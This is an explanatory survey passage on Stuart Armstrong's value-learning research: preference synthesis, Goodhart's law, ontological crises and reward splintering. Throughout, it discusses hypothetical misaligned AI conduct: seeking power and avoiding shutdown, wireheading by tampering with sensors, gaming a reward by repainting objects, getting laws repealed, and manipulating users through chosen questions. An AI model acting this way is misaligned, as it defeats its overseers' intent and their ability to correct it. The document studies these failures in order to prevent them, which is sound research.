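### Values without a common scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite Armstrong's 2019 work as an example of the approach they criticise. They describe someone who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but she may not think they are equally good either. If she did, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, and it might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this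 a *preferential gap*, and cite experiments showing that people have such gaps.

Two numbers can't represent a gap in her preferences, because either one is higher or they are equal. Armstrong's synthesis would still give both countries a score, and an AI that maximised the resulting function might steer her towards one of them, although she has never formed a preference between them.

The usual argument against gaps is that they cost people money. Suppose she swaps a job at home for one abroad, then swaps that for her old job at lower pay. If she has a gap between the foreign job and both versions of the home job, each swap seems permissible, but she ends up worse off. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule addresses Armstrong's concern about losing value for no reason, but not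 his concern about drift, since the job she ends up with may still depend on which offer came first. That may be acceptable for one person's career, but it is more troubling for an AI that shapes everyone's future, where an early accident could have permanent effects.

Their other objections are about what an AI would do with the function. For many utility functions, finding the best action takes more computation than any machine could do, so a real AI could only approximate it. Other researchers have also shown that AI systems maximising a wide range of functions would try to gain power and avoid being switched off.

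One alternative that looks modest is to score an assistant on how well it follows its current instruction and add up the scores over time. This has a similar problem, because the assistant has an incentive to persuade its user to give easier instructions. To remove the incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI should rank outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of instructions, so that it has no preference between different sequences. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale, and that there may be other ways to make a utility maximiser safe.

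More broadly, they would align each AI with standards for its role, negotiated by the people the AI affects. A good shopping assistant might order what the cake eater asks for, remind her that she wanted to cut down, and never trick her. It could do this without a complete account of her values. But Armstrong had in mind an AI powerful enough to determine most of humanity's future, and no established role covers that.

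Despite this criticism, developers still use preferences to train AI. A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes current methods that rank answers, learn from human or AI feedback, or build preferences into a model directly.

### What a rough version could achieve

The full definition of U_H involves millions of answers that nobody will ever give, so a real AI would have to use an approximation, V_H. Armstrong expected V_H to differ greatly from U_H by many formal measures. But he argued that a world that scored very well on V_H would still score well on U_H, because even a poor approximation would rule out the failures people worry about.

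Armstrong's example is an AI that knows people dislike pain and ends all meaningful human contact because it is sometimes painful. Anyone can see that most people don't want total loneliness, and a very intelligent AI could see it too, so it would reject the plan. He found it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise and a smart AI would not, although he advised caution with arguments of this kind.

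A reader objected that the argument relies on the AI's intelligence to repair the definition, which can't happen if designers build the function before giving it to the AI. The AI might understand that people hate loneliness and still cause it, because loneliness scores well on the function it has to maximise. Armstrong replied that the AI would receive the definition of U_H, a way of grounding its terms, and a set of valid ways to approximate it. The AI would then treat V_H as an estimate it could improve.

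That reply depends on the AI aiming at U_H rather than a fixed version of V_H. It also doesn't test the definition of U_H, because intelligence can bring V_H closer to U_H without showing that U_H is what people should want. When the reader asked how anyone could be confident of that, Armstrong pointed to the agenda's safeguards against disaster and said more research was needed. The argument doesn't cover siren worlds either, since people would not recognise them as failures.

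### Optimising a function that is slightly wrong

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A school that rewards teachers for exam results may get pupils who are good at exams and little else. A powerful AI that maximised V_H could exploit the function's errors in the same way. Armstrong had argued that an AI could avoid this by considering many possible utility functions, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, and accounting properly for its uncertainty.

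In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski doubted that a mixture of slightly wrong functions would be much safer than a single one. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, each of which scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Plan X scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, while plan Y scores 0.8 on all ten. X has the higher average, 0.9 to 0.8, so the AI chooses it. If the tenth candidate is the correct one, the AI has chosen a plan with no value. Ignoring a candidate with weight w lowers the average by at most w, and can raise it by up to 1 − w through higher scores on the others. The correct function therefore needs a weight of more than one half to be sure of having any influence.

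Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes that value changes roughly in line with resources. He said that if losing one essential thing ruins a future, designers should combine the candidates with something like the smooth minimum he had suggested for preferences about oneself. A strict minimum would give X a score of 0 and Y 0.8, so the AI would choose Y. Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources, but thought it might help that plausible candidates all have to fit the same evidence about a person, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while completely failing another.

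Demski also pointed out that averaging works reliably only if the correct function is among the candidates. Armstrong replied that a large enough set must include it, because his procedure defines the correct function. Demski still preferred methods that don't need this guarantee, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. The two agreed that more information about the structure of human values would reduce the problem, but didn't settle whether that information could eliminate it.

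In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong wrote that the problem will always remain if the designers miss some key variables. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system often pushes variables to extremes when they aren't part of its objective. For example, an assistant that scores meals only on taste and health might spend a month's wages on slightly better strawberries. Adding more candidate functions won't help if they all leave out the price.

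### Whether anyone needs the theory

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on simulated walkers with biases, thought designers could avoid most of this work. In *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*, a 2019 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that they would probably not need to infer all human values perfectly and then optimise them as far as possible. He preferred AI systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and learn more as they work.

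In a discussion that year, Shah argued to Armstrong that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, so designers only have to give it the goal of finding out and acting accordingly. He accepted that the theorem about behaviour makes it hard to build an explicit system for learning preferences, but he didn't think it would prevent a generally capable AI from learning them. Armstrong answered that such an AI could know what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" has no definition until someone adds assumptions.

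Another participant compared the theory to mathematics 120 years earlier, when the foundations mostly worked but might collapse under pressure, and thought it dangerous to leave the rest to an AI. Shah replied that a good theory of how to point an AI at the goal "try to help the human" might be enough. People may have to work out their preferences eventually, he argued, but not necessarily before building the AI. He was happy for some researchers to work on a theory of preferences, but wasn't convinced that safety depended on it.

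Shah's argument is most convincing in ordinary cases. If the cake eater says she is trying to stop, a helpful assistant has a good idea of what to do without any theory. If her words, habits and considered opinion conflict, "help" could mean several things, and the assistant can't find the right one just by being more intelligent. Asking her is often the best solution, though Armstrong would worry that the questions might change her answer.

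*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) pursues an idea close to Shah's. It studies *assistance games*, in which an assistant and a user share a goal that the assistant can't observe. Because the assistant remains uncertain about the goal, assistance games avoid some incentives to deceive the user. According to the paper, they are hard to use in complex settings because the assistant has to plan under great uncertainty and needs an accurate model of how the user behaves. Building that model again requires assumptions about how people's actions relate to what they want.

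Armstrong also replied that many alternatives to his plan need some information about human values too. Some researchers, for example, want to build low-impact AI, which would change the world as little as possible. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them switch on a green, red or blue light, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth starts a nuclear war or switches on a yellow light. For a utility function that treats yellow light as the worst thing imaginable, nuclear war is the low-impact choice, even though the opposite seems obvious to us. Physics alone can't determine which choice has less impact, because every action has irreversible effects that spread across the universe. Somebody has to specify which effects matter, such as a broken vase, and which don't, such as a disturbed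 air current.

This simplified part of human values should be much easier to define than the whole, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree about what counts as a small effect. A commenter thought Armstrong was demanding too much certainty, since programmers often get good results on problems that can't be solved in full generality. The commenter also argued that an AI that understood the world well would probably never consider a value system built around yellow lights, and believed informal reasoning could justify confidence in such an AI, though not confidence that the risk was below one in a billion. Armstrong's example shows that low impact depends on some human judgement, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for an AI to acquire that judgement.

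### Reasons behind the patches

Armstrong also thought that designers need a theory to repair practical methods of learning what people want. These methods might use what people do, what they say, what they regret, or what they would conclude after long reflection. In everyday life, these usually point to the same preferences. Armstrong compared them to a barometer and a thermometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where the two instruments are interchangeable. When rain arrives, their readings conflict, and nobody can choose between them without knowing what they were supposed to measure.

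Each method also fails in familiar ways. Several Chicago White Sox players tried to lose in 1919, so an observer who assumed that baseball players want to win would have misread their play. People may lie in court, and they pay to be frightened at the cinema. Designers could add an exception for each case they think of, but the failures they couldn't predict would remain.

Armstrong instead explains every exception in terms of the person's internal model. A lie, for instance, counts as an error because it departs from that model. An AI that knows this could apply it to a kind of dishonesty its designers never saw, such as someone exaggerating her preferences to influence the AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that it is easier to generalise from a theory of errors than from a list of them. This is a strong argument for having some theory, even if the synthesis is unfinished. But the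 explanations depend on how well the AI can identify the internal model, which Armstrong considered the harder part of the project.

### What the agenda leaves out

U_H describes a person's preferences at one moment, or over a short period around it. If the period is too short, the function may give too much weight to a passing urge, such as the cake eater's craving at nine o'clock. A longer period gives other people, or the AI, more time to change what she wants. Armstrong was willing to average in her reasonable future preferences, but someone would have to define "reasonable". He thought enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and he would not want that future self's preferences to count today.

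The synthesis corrects mistaken beliefs but not bad character. If someone's cruelty or bigotry doesn't depend on a false belief, the synthesised function will preserve it. Armstrong left the task of limiting the harm to a later stage, when different people's functions are combined.

Moral growth was one of the two problems that worried Armstrong most, along with people's tendency to reject any values a machine assigns to them. A fixed function allows some moral growth. For example, a woman who wants whatever political system helps people flourish can keep that wish while changing her politics as she learns more. But many people also hope their deepest values will improve in ways they can't yet foresee. Designers could make the function gradually less selfish, but Armstrong thought this "feels like a cheat" because it decides in advance where the values will end up. If designers let values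 change freely, the changes might be random. He suggested allowing change within limits and accepting some inefficiency as a result, but had no method for setting the limits.

People might also lose their identities even while getting what they want. Armstrong cited a scenario by Bostrom in which people hand over one mental task after another to machines, until nothing remains of the people the machines were supposed to serve. He wasn't sure that people's preferences about their own identity would prevent this.

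Armstrong gave the whole route about a 10 per cent chance of working, and gave a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods. The second estimate is much easier to justify, since a single good idea about errors or low impact might be enough. In later comments, he argued that progress on extending values would make most other safety methods easier, and that some of those methods would in turn help with values. He had published the agenda because he saw many gaps in the practical details but no large ones in the concepts. He added that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956, planning to make major advances in AI over one summer, could have said the same about their plan.

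## Detecting when the concepts behind a goal come apart

In the 2019 agenda, an AI builds a person's utility function from the ideas she has now. If someone later invented a harmless substitute for cake, the cake eater's function would not determine whether her preferences about cake applied to the substitute. In an August 2020 post, Armstrong looks for a general way for an AI to notice when this happens.

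### From an ideal to the next model

Researchers often deal with unfamiliar situations by imagining a perfect reasoner and then approximating it. For example, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI assigns a probability to every computer program that could be producing its observations. Armstrong thought researchers had studied how well real systems approximate such ideals, but had neglected the step from one imperfect model to the next.

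He argued that morality has no ideal to approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover the correct moral system and others hope to construct one, but neither group has yet produced one that a programmer could use. People do have moral rules of thumb, and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them. An AI may not need a complete moral system. For example, it doesn't need to know how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one.

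An ideal reasoner also gives no warning when a goal becomes unclear. If AIXI learned quantum mechanics, it would shift probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics, using the same update it makes after any observation. Nothing in the calculation would show that a goal about the movement of atoms had lost its clear meaning. Armstrong accepted that a statistician could later describe the change as ordinary learning from evidence, but only by including a feature the old model lacked.

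Looking at the step between models also helps to distinguish an AI's confusion from people's. If a robot's task is to put one Lego block on top of another and it flips the block over instead, anyone can see the mistake, and more feedback will correct it. *Beyond the human training distribution* concerns cases where people are confused too. Its example is an AI chief executive that avoids the obvious ways to cheat at raising the share price, then tries something so strange that people don't have even a vague preference about it.

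In *A possible preference algorithm* (2021), Armstrong used these ideas to restate the 2019 synthesis, which he now called "messy and ad hoc". A partial preference becomes a number,

r(f, F, x, y, ρ),

which measures how much someone prefers feature f to have the value x and not y, while the background features F stay within the range ρ. For the cake eater, f might be tonight's dessert, x cake and y fruit. The background would include her health, and ρ would limit it to the states of health she has in mind. This makes explicit the assumption of normal conditions that the first definition of partial preferences left unstated.

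The AI then fits a reward function R to these numbers by minimising energy, much as before. For every pair of worlds w and w′ that a preference covers, it adds

(R(w) − R(w′) − r)² / n,

where n is the number of preferences that cover that pair. Armstrong no longer gives identity preferences and meta-preferences their own rules. Since the finished reward function will be a feature of the world, people can have ordinary preferences about it, and about how far the AI should respect what they want in future.

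The new version is much simpler, largely because it postpones the hardest part. Terms such as "my future self" are as unclear as "cake", and Armstrong called a safe solution to splintering the key missing piece, one that any method of learning values would need. In one of his examples, a woman has inconsistent preferences and wants to be consistent. The AI could keep her away from situations that reveal the conflict while pushing her towards consistent values. Whether this would help or manipulate her depends on preferences about her own future that she may never have formed.

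### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011) had already described the underlying problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent whose designers define its goal using its *ontology*, its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, it faces an *ontological crisis*, because the old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model. In one of his examples, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent's new quantum model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

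Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world outside the agent. Any signal is only a stand-in for that world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

His own solution is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U gives the utility of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the utility of a new state s. The map can assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. A program chooses φ and a map in the other direction so that each model can replace the other as accurately as possible when predicting the effects of actions and what the sensors will detect.

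De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the place beside each end with the place beside it in the old corridor. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old corridor's two inner places. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new middle place would have scored about 0.5.

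De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and said he wanted only to open the subject. The method also always produces an answer, so it would give the middle place a score of 0.5 without any warning that the original goal might not extend to a longer corridor.

### Models and refinements

Armstrong's framework is designed to detect that kind of ambiguity. He writes a model as

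M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features, such as temperature or colour. E is the set of environments (combinations of feature values) in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian physics, E excludes extreme speeds and very strong gravity. Q is a probability distribution for predicting some features from others.

A second model, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), is a *refinement* of M if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q connects the two models by matching each environment in E*₀, a subset of E*, with one in E, so that every old environment has at least one new counterpart. Usually q drops the details that the old model didn't include.

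This causes no trouble in the case of gases, where a more refined model changes the predicted pressure but not what "pressure" means. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and gives about 25.5 bar for helium and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. The refined model therefore includes features that depend on the kind of gas, and q discards them. A safety system that has to keep the pressure below 23 bar would release some of either gas if it used the ideal gas law, but only helium if it used the van der Waals equation.

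In his summary of the 2020 post, Rohin Shah calls any such division "splintering", as when "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. Armstrong called it a good summary, but his formal definition is narrower: a goal splinters only if the refinement makes the goal ambiguous.

### Rubes and bleggs

To define that ambiguity, suppose R is a reward function on the old model. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the two models can be compared:

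R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e in E*₀.

The equation does not constrain R* outside E*₀, so two refactorings that match on everything in the old model can differ on anything new.

Armstrong uses the same objects as in his model of the sorting robot, which he borrowed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose that an AI's original goal is to count red objects, in a factory that contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs. When a refined model adds texture, shape and glow, the AI could count smooth objects, cubes or dark objects and get the same total. It could also use any weighted mixture

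α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1.

Each feature equals 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights don't all have to be positive. One of Armstrong's examples is

cube + 0.5·smooth + 0.5·dark − red,

which gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 for every rube and 0 for every blegg. The table compares four refactorings.

| Object | Colour only | Texture only | Equal weights | Cube + 0.5·smooth + 0.5·dark − red |
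|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

No test on ordinary rubes and bleggs could reveal that the last reward function penalises redness. Even if the AI could see only an object's colour, it would give the object the right score, because Q links red with the other features of a rube and the AI would infer that a red object is also smooth, dark and cubic. But if the AI had blue paint, it could double its reward by painting every rube blue.

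New features don't always splinter a goal. Suppose the AI learns to tell red from reddish purple and blue from bluish purple. If every rube is red or reddish purple and every blegg is blue or bluish purple, the goal of counting red objects still extends in an obvious way. It splinters only when features that used to occur together no longer do, as in a furred rube.

### What makes an extension natural

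By this definition, a single furred rube would be enough to splinter the goal, even in a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Armstrong noticed a worse problem, which resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

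The equivalent for an AI is a reward function that counts every red object except one particular rube. It matches the original goal on all the training data but differs from it as soon as that rube arrives on the belt, even though the rube is ordinary. Another function could make a similar exception for the next second. If the AI had to treat such functions as serious candidates for its goal, every goal would always be splintering.

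Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which roughly agree with the old reward and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. The refinement splinters the reward if two natural refactorings differ substantially. His more technical version also counts the reward as splintered if no natural refactoring exists. He admits that the definition contains several "weaselly terms". Somebody has to decide what counts as simple, as rough agreement and as a substantial difference, so he prefers to speak of degrees of splintering.

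Choosing the simplest explanation could not distinguish a person's wants from their opposites when the only evidence was her behaviour. It works better here because the training data include rewards. A function that reverses every reward contradicts the data, and one that reverses them only after a certain date needs extra information to specify the date. But how simple a definition is still depends on the features used to write it. Armstrong noted that it makes a big difference whether a model contains the temperature or the difference from a standard temperature. Similarly, in a language whose basic word is "grue", the definition of "green" has to include a date.

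*Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff* suggests that a person's language develops from the distinctions they need to make. A cook needs to distinguish a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most people can call both kitchen knives. People describe new situations with the distinctions they already use, and change them when unusual cases become common enough to make it worthwhile. In the discussion, a reader objected that people mostly add ideas to their mental models and rarely revise old ones. Armstrong replied that the process is usually gradual, and that a single feature can splinter without a dramatic change of outlook. If this is right, an extension of a concept that is natural for one person may be contrived for another, so an AI would need to know whose distinctions to use.

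On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Armstrong about a modern version of grue. The record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a state that no training data covered. Filan asked how an AI would rule out the idea that he wants a high bank balance only until the record reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong answered that such a reversal would normally leave some trace in what Filan says or does. People's other values don't reverse like that either, and if asked, people would say they didn't want theirs to.

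Armstrong also suggested averaging many possible extensions, in the hope that strange ones would cancel out. Filan replied that the average of a value and its opposite is zero. The average stays at the present value only if the departures from it balance, so that for every extension in which Filan stops caring about money there is an equally likely one in which he cares twice as much. That already assumes his current value is the best guess about his future one. The assumption is reasonable, and Armstrong compared it to expecting nature to stay regular, but averaging can't justify it.

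Unnatural extensions are occasionally correct. A reader of the 2020 post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave both alone, so its goal has an exception for one particular rube. The robot could learn this only from information about the manager's purposes, because a preference for simple rules would lead it to empty the case.

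### When to ask and when to be cautious

The theory's most direct use is in deciding when an AI should ask for help. Suppose the AI learns that rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. It checks its training data and finds that this was true of every object, but outside the training room it finds many rubes that contain vanadium. The goal of counting rubes has splintered over a feature that neither the AI nor its trainers had noticed. The AI can detect this only if it can check the feature in its old data, and photographs wouldn't show what was inside the objects.

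The AI should always make this comparison with the original training data. Suppose it can see only colour when it moves from the training room to the wider world. It extends its goal in the only way it can, by counting red objects. It then gains a shape sensor and keeps counting red objects, which is again the natural extension. Neither step looks ambiguous, but when the AI uses both sensors to compare the wider world directly with the training room, it finds that "red" and "cube" fit the training data equally well.

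*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to measure how serious the ambiguity is. Each candidate reward function r receives the weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d is its distance from the given rewards on the training data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to score on r if it pursued r alone. The degree of splintering is then

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

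The first term adds up the best scores the AI could get by pursuing each candidate separately. The second is the best score it could get by pursuing the weighted mixture, so the difference measures how much lower the AI scores because it has to use one policy for all the candidates.

The post's example is an AI that has to make people happy. In training, people who clicked a button marked "happy" also smiled, so the goal might be either clicks or smiles. Suppose each has a weight of one half, and the AI can choose among three policies with these invented scores.

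| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pester people until they click | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Tell jokes and skip the survey | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The best score is 1 for clicks and 1 for smiles, but no policy averages more than 0.8 across the two, so the degree of splintering is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If helping people well were the only policy available, the degree would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The two goals would still differ in principle, but the AI could ignore the difference because the same policy would be best for both.

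This is useful because an AI that stopped to ask about every conceivable ambiguity would never do anything. However, the measure covers only the candidates the AI has considered. If people both click and smile out of politeness, the measure could be zero even though the AI is making everyone miserable. The designers also have to choose the threshold at which a disagreement becomes serious.

A powerful AI can cause splintering through its own actions. During training, for example, "enforce the law" may refer to laws the AI cannot change. Once it can influence legislation, it could achieve perfect enforcement by having most laws repealed. Armstrong thought that an AI should be especially cautious about such changes. An AI can also resolve an ambiguity by learning more. If its goals are to enforce the law and to make people happy, it may not know what to do when the two conflict, until it realises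 that its programmers' approval explains both goals.

When an AI finds that its goal has splintered, it can ask for more examples or choose actions that score reasonably well on all the candidate versions of the goal. Armstrong had criticised other cautious designs for failing to show when caution is necessary. A *quantiliser*, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions, but its designers have to set that fraction without knowing which situations will be dangerous. They could use the degree of splintering to decide when it should be more cautious.

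Asking people also has limits if the AI can predict their answers. It may know that one question would lead them to approve of clicks and another to approve of smiles, so it could choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong suggested giving the AI labelled examples of manipulative and honest questions. He accepted that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually be able to predict and influence those labels too, and would then have to rely on its own judgement.

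### Sensors and hidden disagreements

In the same way, an AI might detect that it is about to deceive itself by *wireheading*, which means taking control of the signal that measures its success and no longer pursuing the success itself. Suppose the AI has a detector for each of five features of rubes and bleggs. A sufficiently detailed model contains ten features, five for the objects and five for the detector readings. The readings always match the objects' features in training, so the AI may learn to maximise the readings instead of the features themselves. Once it considers situations where a detector is faulty or where it could tamper with one, the two goals differ, and it can ask which one its designers meant.

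The AI can ask only if it has kept both goals as candidates. Armstrong pointed out on AXRP that the reward signal always fits the training data perfectly, so the tampering goal will never fit worse than the intended one. He hoped to find a formula that would identify wireheading without any information about human values, and gave this a 40 per cent chance of success.

Splintering can also reveal that people have misunderstood what an AI is doing. Researchers might believe that an image classifier recognises pandas by their white bodies and black arms. They can check that this description matches the classifier's answers on ordinary pictures, then give it to the AI as an interpretation to monitor. If someone alters a picture of a gibbon so that the classifier labels it a panda, the description no longer matches the classifier's answer, and the AI can report that the interpretation has failed.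 *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* points out that reward designers start with a simple account and want a complicated program to follow it, which reverses the interpretability researcher's task of finding a simple account of what a complicated program does.

### Keeping the background the same

Some features never vary in training, so a reward function can fit the data without including them. For example, an AI trained to tell happy people from sad people has only humans in its training data. It might later replace people with cheerful humanoid robots, because nothing in its training taught it to prefer humans to robots.

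Armstrong's *feature-preserving reward* penalises unusual worlds. He starts with log Q(e), which is close to zero for environments that are common in the training model and very negative for rare ones. He then combines this with the training reward R:

(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e),

where max R is the highest reward in the training environments. For ordinary rewards this behaves sensibly. The first factor is positive and the second negative, so the product is a penalty that shrinks as the reward rises or the environment becomes more typical.

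The formula fails when R reaches or exceeds its training maximum. At the maximum, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero however strange the environment is. If the AI finds a way to exceed the maximum, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so stranger environments score higher. In the table, max R is 10, and the last column shows what happens if designers add log Q to the reward.

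| Outcome | R | Q | Product | R + log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are fairly happy | 8 | 0.01 | −9.2 | 3.4 |
| Robots match the happiest people | 10 | 0.000000001 | 0 | −10.7 |
| Robots exceed the happiest people | 12 | 0.000000001 | 41.4 | −8.7 |

An AI that used the product would prefer the robots, which is what Armstrong wanted to prevent. He also suggested adding a multiple of the product to the original reward, but this doesn't help, because the product still contributes nothing at the maximum. Adding log Q directly keeps the penalty, as long as designers give log Q enough weight.

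Even a penalty that worked would be far too restrictive, as Armstrong acknowledged. If the date is one of the features, everything after the end of training is unusual. The existence of people who differ from those in the training data would also lower the score. He proposed letting designers name features that may vary freely, such as time, and give examples that separate features people care about from those they don't. For example, patients who recover from cancer live longer, but they also complain of pain and pay more tax. An AI that learned from their records should preserve the longer lives, but the designers would have to tell it that it need not preserve the complaints or the higher tax payments.

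This leaves the designers with much of the work the method was supposed to spare them. They have to anticipate which features should be free to change, and each feature they allow to change gives the AI another way to go wrong.

### Honour and happiness

Armstrong's best evidence that moral concepts splinter is the history of honour. He imagines that Homer programmed an AI to increase people's honour. In various times and places, honour has meant reputation, personal integrity, chastity, noble rank, a readiness to take revenge and a right to go first. Someone in a society where these went together could have felt that honour was a single thing. Today they are clearly different, and an AI that maximised one might destroy another.

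His second example is gender. In middle-class Victorian England, an observer who knew that someone wore dresses in public could predict whether that person could vote, and whether she could own property once married. An AI built then to "protect women" might have preserved all those restrictions together. By the 1960s most British people still used the same two categories, but an observer could predict much less about someone's life from them.

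The concept of happiness may splinter in future. Happy people usually have friends, good health, interesting thoughts and some freedom. They are also living creatures with continuous memories and a sense of who they are. Armstrong was confident that being made of carbon is not essential to happiness. He was less sure about continuity of experience, and believed the question has no answer until people choose one. Even so, he thought some answers are clearly wrong, such as counting statues of smiling people as happy.

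*Reward splintering for AI design* explains why such choices are harder for goals than for descriptions. A psychologist might find it convenient to use a separate word for the contentment of people whose amnesia stops them forming new memories. But if an AI has the goal of increasing happiness, and the definition of happiness excludes these people, it may sacrifice their contentment to other aims. The post favours including them and excluding a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever.

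The historical examples support the claim that ideas that once went together can stop doing so, but they also show how hard this is to notice in time. Homer's AI would have needed separate features for reputation and integrity before it could detect a conflict between them. Armstrong asked readers what advice they would have given Homer, and ruled out "use our concepts instead" because ours will splinter too.

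### New inputs or a new model

Shah considered ambiguity in new situations "extremely important and fundamental" to alignment, and thought splintering could be a fruitful approach for researchers who wanted a more formal treatment. Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, liked the mathematics but objected that Armstrong had combined two different problems.

Holtman imagined a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat is out of distribution for this classifier, so it gets the answer wrong, but its model has the same features and probabilities as before. Holtman argued that a change in inputs can put a system out of distribution, whereas splintering happens when the system changes its own model.

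Armstrong asked why it mattered to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from dangerous changes of model, since a method for one problem might work for the other. Holtman replied that the distinction matters for prevention, because engineers can deal with unfamiliar inputs by improving the environment or teaching the system to recognise them, whereas dangerous changes of model call for changes to the learning system. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same. Armstrong was most interested in remedies that the AI could carry out without anyone switching it off. He later described the two problems on AXRP as ends of a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a new theory of physics.

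The formalism can represent Holtman's example. One type of refinement in Armstrong's technical post keeps the same features but enlarges E, the set of environments. If E contained only black cats and white dogs, adding white cats is a refinement and the reward splinters, but if E contained every possible picture from the start, nothing has changed. The formalism therefore covers both problems, but whether it detects a particular case depends on which environments someone included in E, so Holtman's distinction remains useful to anyone building a detector.

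Holtman also recommended avoiding splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which every later model would keep. This is close to the solution that de Blanc rejected, and it has the same weakness. Holtman warned that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree, and as one part of a process for handling such situations automatically.

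### Prediction or redescription

Armstrong's slides for a talk on the formalism, *“Generalised” models*, restate a long list of safety problems as cases of splintering. In wireheading, "the reward channel" diverges from "the desired behaviour", and in Goodhart problems, the measure diverges from what people wanted it to measure. Low impact means keeping the world's features similar to what they were before. Armstrong had already acknowledged in the 2020 post that fitting everything into one framework is not necessarily a good sign, since "cure-alls cure nothing".

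The slides also list weaknesses of the formalism, which he had expressed in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. Changes to the set of environments fit category theory well, but features and improvements to the probabilities do not, which makes the transitions between models hard to understand. This is a serious gap because those transitions were the reason for the approach.

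On AXRP, he said that universality is easy to achieve in mathematics, and that the formalism is so general that he could easily construct examples where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails. He had developed it mainly to reassure himself that the theory would cover any change of model, however strange. He didn't know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking, and he expected experiments to settle that.

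The framework can describe any outcome, so researchers can test it only after choosing specific features, candidates and thresholds. If two features always occurred together in training and later separate, a system that represents both should be able to detect the separation before anyone tells it the right answer. That would be an improvement on a classifier that confidently applies one rule. However, the framework doesn't determine which rule an ordinary network will learn. It can describe why an agent trained on the video game CoinRun might run to the right-hand end of the level and ignore the coin, but nobody could have predicted that behaviour from the framework alone.

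## Extending a concept to situations it was not defined for

Once an AI notices that a concept no longer fits, it has to work out what the concept should mean from then on. The answer depends on whether it extends the rule it has been using or the original examples. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a small environment where the only dogs happen to be small and black, so the rule "is it small and black?" identifies them perfectly. The wider world also contains white poodles and black rocks. A program that extends the rule will call the rocks dogs and reject the poodles. One that looks for other things that resemble the original dogs should come close to the usual meaning of the word.

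Concept extrapolation therefore starts from the examples, and treats any single rule that fits them as provisional.

### Several goals from one set of examples

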